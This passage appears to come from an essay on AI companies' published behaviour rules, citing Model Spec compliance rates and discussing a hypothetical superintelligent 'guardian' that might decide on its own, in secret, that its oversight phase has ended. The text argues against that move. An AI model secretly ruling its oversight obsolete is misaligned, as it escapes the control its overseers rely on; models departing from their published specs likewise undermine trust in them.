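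These documents describe how the companies want their models to behave, but the models don't always comply. In OpenAI's tests, compliance with the Model Spec ranged from 72% for GPT-4o to 89% for GPT-5 Thinking, and was 87% for the later GPT-5.4 Thinking. Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* warns that Claude's behaviour might not always match the ideals it describes. But because the rules are public, outsiders can check whether the models follow them.

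Anthropic's rule may cover only the current phase of development, as the guardian's advocate could argue, and a proven superintelligence might belong to a later one. But a guardian that decided by itself, in secret, that the phase had ended would already be escaping the oversight that the rule protects.
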